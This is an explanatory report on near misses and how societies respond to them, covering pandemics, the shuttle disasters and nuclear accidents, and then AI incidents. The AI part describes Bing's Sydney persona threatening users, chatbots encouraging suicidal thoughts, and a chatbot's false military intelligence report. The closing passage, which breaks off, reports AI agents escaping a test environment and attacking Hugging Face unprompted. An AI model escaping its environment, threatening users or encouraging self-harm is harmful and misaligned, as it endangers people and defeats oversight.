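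But SARS was also easier to stop because patients rarely infected anyone before they had symptoms and were most infectious some days into the illness, whereas people with COVID-19 often spread it before they felt ill or without ever feeling ill. Suppose each case of a disease would infect three people without isolation, and doctors isolate every patient perfectly as soon as symptoms begin. If a tenth of transmission happens before symptoms, each case infects 0.3 people and the outbreak dies out. If half does, each case infects 1.5 people and the outbreak grows. The measures that worked in 2003 would not have stopped a virus as deadly as SARS that spread like COVID-19, however frightened people were.

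By June 2020, New Zealand had stopped COVID-19 from spreading domestically by closing its borders and imposing strict measures early. Few countries are as isolated, so others might not have managed it. Still, the disease was evidently severe enough for one government to attempt elimination, and most governments with the same information chose not to.

A deadlier virus would also have created a political difficulty. *Mechanics of Pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a large share of patients need intensive care, a country has to keep infections very low to avoid overwhelming its hospitals. If it succeeds, most people will not know anyone who is ill, and the restrictions may look like an overreaction. Public health researchers call this the *prevention paradox*. Measles vaccination had a similar effect, making the disease so rare that some parents saw little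 need for the vaccine.

### Preparing for the next pandemic

Estimates of the pandemic's worldwide death toll range from about 15 million to 35 million. The emergency response was in some ways extraordinary. Billions of people changed their daily lives, and companies developed effective vaccines in less than a year. But very little of this automatically makes the next pandemic less likely or less harmful.

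The American government had good reason to prepare. In September 2019, as Atkeson recounts, the President's Council of Economic Advisers put the chance of a flu pandemic at 4 per cent a year, and estimated that a bad one could kill over half a million Americans and do nearly $4 trillion of damage. If every such pandemic were that bad, the expected loss would be about $160 billion a year. The milder flu pandemic of 2009 had also exposed a weakness in the national stockpile, which gave out about 85 million respirator masks. The government had mostly not replaced them when COVID-19 arrived.

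Atkeson and Kissler want lasting investment in data as well as vaccines. The United States never tested a representative sample of its population for past infection, so they had to rely on blood donors and on patients whose doctors had ordered blood tests. With better data, a government could restrict the activities that spread a virus most and leave others alone. They compare the investment in data to the large sums that governments spent on economic statistics after the Second World War.

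Contreras and colleagues propose monitoring animals, sewage and the environment for warning signs before a human outbreak is visible. They argue that measures introduced only after an outbreak is detected are bound to be late and expensive. But early signals are often ambiguous, so a government that acts on them will sometimes disrupt people's lives unnecessarily. The United States began a national programme of sewage monitoring in 2020, one of the clearer examples of an emergency measure that outlasted the emergency.

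International rules came more slowly. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, but postponed its most disputed part, on how countries share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. The agreement could not open for signature until countries settled that part in an annex, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect, so its adoption did not yet bind anyone. The United States had given notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO. Amendments to the older International Health Regulations took effect in September 2025, but the United States rejected them.

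Funding has followed a similar pattern. The World Bank and the WHO estimated in 2022 that preparing for pandemics would require about $10 billion a year in extra international funding. The Pandemic Fund, created that year to provide some of it, raised about $2 billion in its first round. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, a type that includes two of the most widely used COVID-19 vaccines.

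Public spending, like private caution, seems to have fallen as the danger did. Atkeson observes that American states and cities often tied their restrictions to current infections or hospital admissions and relaxed them as the numbers fell. This can make sense for restrictions that keep people at home, but much less so for a stockpile or a vaccine programme, which a country has to pay for when hardly anyone is ill.

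## The space shuttle and Three Mile Island: near misses with opposite results

Organizations also have to decide how careful to be, often after learning of a danger from a fault that did little or no damage. NASA knew about two such faults on the space shuttle for years and kept flying it. One destroyed *Challenger* in 1986 and the other *Columbia* in 2003, killing seven astronauts each time. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did the public almost no physical harm, yet it changed how the United States ran and regulated its reactors.

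### O-ring damage before Challenger

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, with the second ring as a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. But in a 1977 test the joint opened under pressure, though Thiokol had predicted it would close. NASA kept the design even though engineers at its Marshall Space Flight Center objected repeatedly, calling Thiokol's position on it "completely unacceptable" in a January 1979 memo.

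On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of the rings by 0.053 inches. This was the deepest damage ever found in a joint between segments, but managers did not discuss it at the review before the next launch. In December 1982 NASA accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup, and it listed loss of the mission, vehicle and crew as the result of a leak. The shuttle programme's rules required a backup, so NASA waived that requirement for this joint in March 1983. Several managers still assumed that the backup would nearly always work.

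More damage followed in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held. NASA treated the difference, about 5 per cent, as a safety margin and continued to fly. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint, next to the booster's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and failed to seal. The latest calculation had put the maximum at 0.070. In response, NASA placed a formal hold on launches, then waived it for the flights that followed.

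NASA at first expected no damage, then accepted damage within a calculated limit, and finally kept flying when the damage was more than twice that limit. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette".

The night before *Challenger*'s last launch was unusually cold, and Thiokol's engineers advised against flying. Rings in the joints between segments had been damaged on some earlier flights. Managers looked at the temperatures of only those flights and saw no pattern, because the damage had occurred at temperatures from 53 to 75°F. Across all earlier flights, rings had been damaged on all four at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 warmer ones, and *Challenger*'s joints were at 31°F.

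The pattern also holds if we count only the flights after early 1984, when NASA began testing the joints for leaks at a higher air pressure. The higher pressure may have blown holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and all four cold flights came after the change, so the new tests could have explained the pattern instead of temperature. In the Commission's flight-by-flight record, six of the 15 flights after the change had damage in these joints, including all four cold ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the six damaged ones would have been about one in 90.

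Some engineers were alarmed, so complacency was only part of the problem. Robert Ebeling, an engineer at Thiokol, thought the company should ship no more boosters until it had fixed the joint. Asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Five days before the launch, NASA's tracking system listed the O-ring problem as closed, although Thiokol was still working on a repair. Managers later said this was a clerical error. The Presidential Commission concluded that the people who made the final decision did not know about the O-rings' recent problems or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. It also concluded that they would probably have waited if they had known.

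### Foam strikes before Columbia

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank. The original design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris, because the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles were so fragile that pressing a thumbnail into some parts left a mark. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the tiles, and NASA had to replace more than 300. Photographs show foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which pictures were available, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

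NASA usually responded to foam loss by repairing the orbiter. After a large piece of foam came off in 1983, managers declared the problem resolved because workers had fixed the tiles, although nobody had corrected the cause. In 1992 a piece about 26 by 10 inches broke away, and inspectors found the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office called this an "accepted flight risk", while another said it wasn't a safety issue. The shuttle programme's manager had cited foam damage to the *Challenger* inquiry as an example of how well the programme handled risk.

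In October 2002 foam from the same part of the tank dented a fitting on one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts wanted to classify this as an anomaly, which would have required the agency to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers rejected the recommendation and asked for a report instead. They were trying to finish a section of the International Space Station on time, and they let the report's deadline slip until after two more flights. On the second of these, in January 2003, foam struck *Columbia*'s left wing during launch, and the orbiter broke up during reentry.

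NASA reacted very differently the next time a large piece of foam broke off. BTW Media reports that this happened in July 2005, on the first shuttle flight after the accident, and that the foam came from another area of the tank. The crew came home safely, but NASA paused flights again and changed the design.

### How a fault becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process at NASA the *normalization of deviance*. People in an organization notice something that breaks their own standards, find an explanation for it and carry on. When nothing terrible happens, they widen the standard to include it, then judge the next deviation against the wider standard. *History As Cause* (2003), a chapter of the Columbia report, applies Vaughan's term to the history of both accidents.

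Vaughan looked for misconduct in the *Challenger* case by examining three of the most controversial apparent rule violations. In a passage quoted in *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, on the website Aerossurance, Vaughan reports that they were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". The waivers, for example, were an official procedure. If Vaughan is right, enforcing the rules more strictly would not have been enough to prevent the accident, because the rules allowed managers to accept more and more damage.

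Managers had some reason to be reassured by safe flights. Suppose an engineer initially thinks it equally likely that foam will destroy one shuttle in every 100 flights or one in every 10,000. After 100 safe flights, the engineer should lower the probability of the 1-in-100 risk from 50 per cent to 27 per cent. The estimated risk to the next flight falls by a little under half. This might justify worrying slightly less about foam, but it hardly justifies treating it as a maintenance job. Safe flights were even less reassuring about the O-rings, because damage far above the predicted maximum suggested that the engineers did not understand the joint.

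Hindsight makes it easy to judge NASA too harshly. After a disaster, investigators search for ignored warnings and usually find some, but nobody makes a similar search after a flight that goes well. Shuttles had many other faults that never destroyed one, so we can't infer from the two accidents how often accepting a near miss is a mistake.

### Experiments on near misses

Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers can hold the danger constant and vary the outcome. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager who narrowly escaped failure about as highly as the one who succeeded, and rated the one who failed significantly worse. An organization that judges its managers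 this way will sometimes promote people whose risky decisions happened to turn out well.

In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course of action. In one version, they ran the daily operations of a Mars rover in a computer simulation and could look up estimates of the damage to its wheels. In one experiment, according to the Dillon and Tinsley supplement, both groups received data on failures, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses. People with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option.

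The participants seemed to feel safer without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people had updated their estimates of the risk, as the engineer in the foam example does, but concluded that what had changed was mainly how dangerous the situation felt. In *Close encounters*, Dillon suggests that near misses affect how people picture the consequences of a hazard more than how likely they think it is. If so, repeating the odds to a complacent manager may not help much.

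Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks afterwards, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened encouraged people to take precautions. The pattern held for evacuating a home before a hurricane, going on a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different amounts of expertise. Most near misses can be interpreted either way, including those in which an AI agent gets out of a test environment and does little damage.

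Seeing a near miss as alarming may only cancel the false reassurance it would otherwise give. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, told some participants that an earlier hurricane had narrowly missed and done no harm. These participants were less likely to protect themselves from the next hurricane than either those told about a near miss with obvious damage or those told about no near miss. So the participants who heard about the damaging near miss may have been about as careful as they would have been without hearing about it.

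These were mostly choices about imaginary hazards, and people may behave differently in a real storm. In 1996 many residents of South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. According to Dillon, a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter found that the false alarm had only a minor influence on whether people evacuated for Hurricane Fran later that year. But evacuating for Bertha was a precaution that proved unnecessary. NASA escaped harm without taking a precaution, which may be a stronger reason to become complacent.

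### What changed after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a cooling fault, which mechanical failures and operators' mistakes made worse. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) describes the harm from the small release of radioactive material as "too small to measure". About 140,000 people left the area anyway, according to the newsletter The Option Space. Officials had contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and its cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier.

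The nuclear industry had also ignored a near miss. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The plant was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. A stuck valve and the same mistake by operators caused the meltdown at Three Mile Island 18 months later. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged it to warn its customers, but no warning had reached them.

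After the meltdown, President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny. Its report led the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to make major reforms in operator training, emergency planning and the design of equipment for its users. By December 1979 the industry had also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares its evaluations among their owners. The owners had good reason to pay for this because a second accident at any plant would have turned the public against all of them.

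Orders for nuclear reactors in the United States were already falling before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often say ended reactor building there. AI Impacts, citing a 2013 article by Hultman and Koomey, notes that utilities had also cancelled many planned plants by then and that safety regulation was already becoming stricter. After the accident, public support for nuclear power suffered, utilities cancelled many planned reactors between 1980 and 1984, and the government approved no new ones until 2012. But utilities still completed dozens of reactors that they had already started.

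The accident probably made the nuclear industry's existing problems worse. New safety requirements raised costs, and investors had seen a new reactor lose all its value in a morning. The accident's role in the changes to training and inspection is much clearer, because they dealt directly with what had gone wrong and began within months. Those changes were also closer to an adequate response than the cancellations were. If utilities burned more coal because they had fewer reactors, the added air pollution may well have killed more people than the accident did.

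### Why a harmless accident caused so much alarm

The psychologist Paul Slovic offered an explanation in *Perception of Risk* (1987). An accident has *signal value* when it suggests something about future accidents. A train crash may kill many people but cause little wider alarm, because the public thinks it understands trains. A small accident involving an unfamiliar technology can cause enormous alarm if people take it as a sign that much worse accidents are possible.

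An example with invented numbers shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose a country has 70 reactors, and the worst kind of accident would kill 10,000 people. If experts believe that each reactor has a one-in-100,000 chance of such an accident each year, they expect an average of seven deaths a year. An accident that kills nobody might convince them that the chance is one in 10,000, which would raise the expected deaths to 70 a year. A train crash that kills 50 people may not change their estimate of future train deaths.

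In the epidemic model, an accident's signal value is what people can learn from it about hidden harm. People can misread it, as anyone did in 1979 who thought the Three Mile Island plant had poisoned the surrounding area. They can also miss it. NASA classed a fault as "in-family" if it had happened before and the engineers believed they understood it. Once managers had put foam strikes in this category, they learned nothing new from another one, and only a very unusual strike would have worried them.

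The accident at Three Mile Island was also harder to ignore than a damaged O-ring. It did little harm to the public, but it destroyed an expensive reactor, which was a severe loss for the company that owned the plant. A scorched ring cost NASA almost nothing, while grounding the shuttle would have been very expensive. The shuttle managers who decided whether the damage was a warning also had a schedule to keep. At Three Mile Island, the press, a presidential commission and 140,000 frightened people all influenced whether the accident was treated as a warning.

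American nuclear regulation now relies less on visible damage. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* explains that people in the field call an event a near miss when it raises the risk of damage to the reactor core enough for the NRC to send an inspection team. The event doesn't have to hurt anyone, and the plant's owner doesn't decide whether it was important. But the regulator would not count an event it failed to recognize as dangerous, so the number of near misses recorded depends partly on how alert the regulator is.

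### Chernobyl and policy windows

Three Mile Island led to no treaty. Foreign governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but the accident harmed nobody outside the United States, and the Americans could correct its causes themselves. The table compares it with three later events, using figures from AI Impacts and The Option Space.

| Event | Estimated harm | International response |
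| --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Too small to measure | Voluntary measures |
| Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | No immediate deaths, but a higher risk of skin cancer | A binding treaty in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 deaths within three months, and perhaps 9,000 later cancer deaths | Two binding conventions within five months |
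| Fukushima, 2011 | Perhaps 130 later cancer deaths | A non-binding action plan |

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected high radiation two days later. Of the two conventions adopted soon afterward, one requires countries to give early notice of an accident whose effects could cross borders, and the other arranges emergency assistance. Neither requires anyone to make a reactor safer. Countries did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994, so the quick response to Chernobyl addressed the Soviet silence and left the danger of another explosion to slower efforts.

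The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy changes happen when people recognize a problem, someone has a workable solution ready, and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. This opens a *policy window*, which may close soon, so it also matters whether anyone is prepared to push a proposal through quickly.

In 1986 much of the preparation for an international agreement was already done. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties, and it had issued voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance in the previous two years. The Soviet Union was already a member, and its leaders were moving towards greater openness and were under heavy pressure from their neighbours. The Option Space expresses doubt that governments could have agreed on two conventions so quickly without the IAEA.

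The ozone treaty took even more preparation. Chemists warned in 1974 that a group of industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The industry successfully resisted regulation for a decade. By the time scientists discovered the ozone hole, the UN's environment programme had set up a framework for negotiations and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for the gases.

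These conditions are easier to recognize afterwards than to use for prediction. Once a treaty exists, it is easy to find someone who had a draft ready and to describe the mood as favourable. The Option Space also chose cases that often come up in debates about AI, not a representative sample of disasters. Fukushima is a useful check. The IAEA was at least as capable in 2011 as in 1986, and the accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, yet governments agreed only to a voluntary plan. Two differences are that most of Fukushima's harm stayed within Japan and that the most obvious gaps in international law had already been filled.

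The response to Three Mile Island helped prepare the nuclear industry to respond to Chernobyl. In 1982 the IAEA began sending teams of experts to review safety at plants whose governments invited them. After the 1986 accident, nuclear operators around the world set up an association, modelled on INPO, to inspect one another's plants.

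## Chatbots, deepfakes and a military close call: AI harms that came one at a time

Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023. The chatbot's persona, Sydney, soon caused public alarm by threatening some users and telling a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. Nobody came to harm. Microsoft quickly limited each conversation to five questions, because the chatbot became more erratic in long ones, and loosened the limit as it made other changes. People kept using Bing, and in March Microsoft announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users for the first time.

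The alarm soon faded. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern Branwen argues that people got used to Sydney as Microsoft patched one outburst after another, and some even set its words to music. Branwen also argues that the patches never fixed the underlying problem. In 2024, people could still bring out a Sydney-like persona in Meta's Llama 3.1, which had probably learned it from text on the web, but this drew little attention.

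It is hard to show that familiarity was the reason. People may also have calmed down because Microsoft had made the outbursts rarer, or because nothing bad had come of them. The Llama case suggests that Microsoft's patches were not the whole explanation, since the behaviour came back in that model and hardly anyone minded. But few people used the raw version of the model, where the persona was most striking.

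### Deaths and mental-health crises linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company and Google that October. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had confided in OpenAI's ChatGPT before his suicide, sued OpenAI. Most of the well-known cases involve teenagers, but adults have also had crises, including delusions that chatbots seemed to encourage.

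In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users had conversations in a given week that contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Another 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so those shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

These figures show how many people in distress use ChatGPT, but not whether it made them worse. So many people use chatbots that some who die by suicide will have talked to one recently, whatever effect it had. Newspapers also don't report the cases where a chatbot persuades someone to call a friend instead.

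The companies did make changes. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters that November. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits from several families.

California passed a law on companion chatbots within a year of the first of these lawsuits. Since January 2026, it has required companies that offer these chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. A New York law with similar aims took effect in November 2025. These laws are narrow, but they are close to an adequate response to the visible part of the harm, because they address the fault that the lawsuits described and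 complying costs companies little compared with that harm.

Overall chatbot use kept growing. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) cites figures showing that ChatGPT grew from 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to about 850 million in December. Character.AI grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. The precaution rule predicts something like this, because most users never discuss suicide with a chatbot and have little reason to think they are in danger. The totals can't show whether parents of vulnerable teenagers kept their children away from chatbots. Character.AI's annual figures also capture little of any effect from its ban on open-ended chat for minors, which came at the end of 2025.

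Mengesha and colleagues also estimated how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. By their estimate, this happened in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But conversations in which users sought support on these subjects rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60 per cent to 33 per cent.

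A reversal late in 2025 is not visible in the annual totals, so the table below applies the same assumptions to single weeks. The July figure for users is based on steady growth during the year.

| Month | US weekly users of chatbots | Users seeking such support each week | Share of bad replies | Conversations that go badly each week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | 34 million | 51,000 | 60% | 31,000 |
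| July 2025 | about 160 million | 240,000 | 60% | 140,000 |
| December 2025 | 243 million | 365,000 | 8% | 29,000 |

On these assumptions, there were slightly fewer bad conversations a week at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2024, even though seven times as many people were using chatbots.

The assumptions are rough. The shares of bad replies come from OpenAI's own tests, which used deliberately difficult conversations, so the shares probably overstate how often ordinary conversations go badly. The tests may also miss failures that appear only after thousands of messages, as in some of the reported deaths. Other companies' chatbots may be better or worse than ChatGPT. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors in their annual estimates, they found a 59 per cent chance that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, and a 10 per cent chance that harm per conversation had risen.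 In the remaining cases, the trends were too uncertain to classify.

If the improvement is real, its cause is unclear. The largest drop in bad replies came with GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, almost three weeks before Raine's parents sued. OpenAI may have made that improvement in response to previous deaths and complaints, or simply to make a better product. The lawsuit may have contributed to the further drop in October.

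### Why incident counts do not measure risk

Raw counts of reported incidents can exaggerate how quickly chatbots are becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a collection of news reports run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), for American cases of chatbots and self-harm. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left one case in 2024 and three in 2025.

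The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries described one suicide each. Two of the 2025 entries covered large-scale harm, such as suicidal thoughts among ChatGPT users. The researchers had a language model estimate the harm behind all the entries, and its total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

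The number of recorded incidents is roughly the amount of use times the harm per use times the share of harmful events that someone reports. If use triples, harm per use falls by 45 per cent, and journalists become twice as likely to report each case, recorded incidents more than triple even though each use is safer. Media attention can raise the share reported suddenly, because after one shocking death, reporters look for others.

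News reports also favour sudden, dramatic events, especially in English-speaking countries, over slow or private harm. If someone gradually becomes more isolated while talking to a chatbot every night, probably nobody will record it as an incident.

Public health agencies have long had to work with incomplete data like this. Abraham, Chen and colleagues adapted the agencies' methods to AI in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). They defined six phases for a type of incident, from not yet observed to rare because safeguards work. They tried to identify the current phase from the AI Incident Database, after correcting where they could for reporting delays, media attention and the amount of use.

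Abraham and colleagues were able to test this against better data for driverless cars. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. The researchers used the same rules to assign a phase to each month from January 2019 to February 2025, once from the database and once from the official collision reports.

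The two results agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7 per cent. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was

(0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

Much of the disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 54 per cent of the months, while companies reported at least one collision in every month, so the two could not have agreed more than 46 per cent of the time. The database also includes only crashes that made the news, whereas the official reports include minor bumps. It could miss hundreds of these and still record the crashes that matter most, but its monthly counts were almost useless as a guide to how often the cars were colliding.

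Abraham and colleagues then read the news reports themselves and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. They argue that a panel of experts could use the database this way even without official figures. This is plausible, but the researchers already knew the history of driverless cars, and a panel judging an unfamiliar technology as its problems emerged would find the task harder.

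Better data would not always settle whether a product is becoming safer. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the cars drove more miles. The number of incidents per million miles seemed to fall, but the decline was so small that it could have been due to chance.

### Sexual deepfakes and deepfake fraud

With driverless cars, visible harm led to a quick response. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber immediately suspended its driverless tests and several states investigated. Incidents across the industry returned to their usual level within 6 to 12 months. Abraham and colleagues point out that a few identifiable companies ran the cars under government permits. By contrast, anonymous users had copied deepfake software thousands of times before any regulator was responsible for it.

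A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a person made with AI. Sexual deepfakes mostly target women and girls, some of them schoolgirls whose classmates made the images. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift got tens of millions of views on X (formerly Twitter), which then blocked searches for her name for a few days. X hadn't made the software used to create the images, but it could act against them because they had reached so many people through its network.

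Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents of all kinds from March 2017 to September 2025. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of deepfake software, they found that incidents rose above their earlier level in March 2022 and remained higher for 43 months. They attribute the rise to the release of the face-swapping programs Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, so they can't have caused the earlier rise. They could have contributed to the 2023 surge in unadjusted counts.

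The researchers also looked for drops after particular policies, and the clearest followed TikTok's restrictions on misleading deepfakes in August 2020. They found no comparable drop after broader measures, such as the European Union's AI Act or the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI safety by 28 countries and the EU. They conclude that rules work when they reach the platforms that spread deepfakes.

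That conclusion makes sense, but these results are weak evidence for it. Very few deepfake incidents were recorded in 2020, so a handful more or fewer could have changed the result for TikTok. The broader measures were also unlikely to have had much effect by September 2025. The Bletchley Declaration was a non-binding statement mainly about the most capable AI systems, and the AI Act's requirement to label deepfakes had not yet come into force.

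Other cases support the conclusion better. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that turned ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and several of the sites later went offline. MrDeepfakes, the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025 after a company it depended on stopped providing services to it. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked X's chatbot, Grok, after X users had it make sexualized images of large numbers of real women. X then restricted Grok's image editing.

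In May 2025 the United States passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including deepfakes. Hardly anyone in Congress voted against it. A Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nudes of her when she was 14 was among those who campaigned for the law. Since May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Abraham and colleagues' data end before this removal rule took effect, so they can't show whether it works. The law gives many victims a remedy they did not have before, but it does much less about people who make deepfakes with software on their own computers and never post them on a large platform.

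Deepfake fraud has been harder to deal with. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of senior colleagues. Fraud was already illegal, so the main difficulty was catching the criminals and preventing the payments. Regulators did respond to some specific tricks. In February 2024, a few weeks after automated calls imitating President Biden's voice told people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary, American regulators confirmed that automated calls with AI-generated voices were illegal without the recipient's consent.

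Nobody can say with confidence how common deepfake fraud is or whether each attempt is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify the trend in deepfake scams but could not, because criminals do not disclose how many people they target and failed attempts go unreported when people hang up on a suspicious call and tell no one. For the same reasons, there is no good measure of how many people still use deepfake software to commit fraud.

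Even so, people strongly want a clear answer. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the *Guardian* reported "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The study was that blog post, which was itself based on collected news reports. The claim may well be true, but reporting the post as news makes the original evidence look stronger than it is.

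### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, the American military circulated an intelligence report that said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the episode public on CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

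CNN's account came from four people familiar with the episode. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached a false conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format made it look reliable.

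Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the intelligence more closely and stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". This is one person's judgement, and China might have only protested if the ship had been boarded. Apparently no harm occurred, but the possible harm was enormous. The ship's crew and the Americans sent to board it would have been the first to suffer if the operation had gone ahead.

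Within days of the incident becoming public, three senior Democratic senators asked for the inspectors general, who are internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to investigate it, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). The senators also wanted the inspectors general to examine reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated map data in an American strike on Minab, Iran. They criticized a Defense Department strategy that, in their view, treated oversight as an obstacle to adopting AI quickly.

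Oversight had been thin before the incident. In February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Schuler, summarizing CNN's reporting, notes that different parts of the military used different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for checking AI-generated information. The department's general principles required its AI to be reliable and its staff to exercise judgement, but they did not stop the false report from circulating.

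The military's use of AI grew quickly over the same period. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI platform, had 80,000 users when it launched in December 2025 and 1.5 million daily users by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In September, the Pentagon's top AI officer rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

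This growth doesn't show that users dismissed the incident. Most of them could not have known about it before September, and the analyst may have used a different chatbot. Officials who knew had several months to tighten the rules for everyone, but what they did in private is unknown. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

As with the near misses at NASA, people can interpret the outcome as evidence that the system worked or as luck. Officials found the error before anyone boarded the ship, which is reassuring if the military always re-examines the evidence before such an operation. It is much less reassuring if they found it only because one official happened to be suspicious, since the next false report might go unquestioned. The senators also asked investigators to find out whether other serious failures in AI targeting had gone undisclosed, which would help show how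 much the military had been relying on luck.

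## The Hugging Face breach and other AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents carried out the attack themselves over several days without being told to, whereas in the case of the Chinese ship, people nearly acted on a chatbot's mistake.

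### How the attack happened

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company wanted to know what its models could do, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

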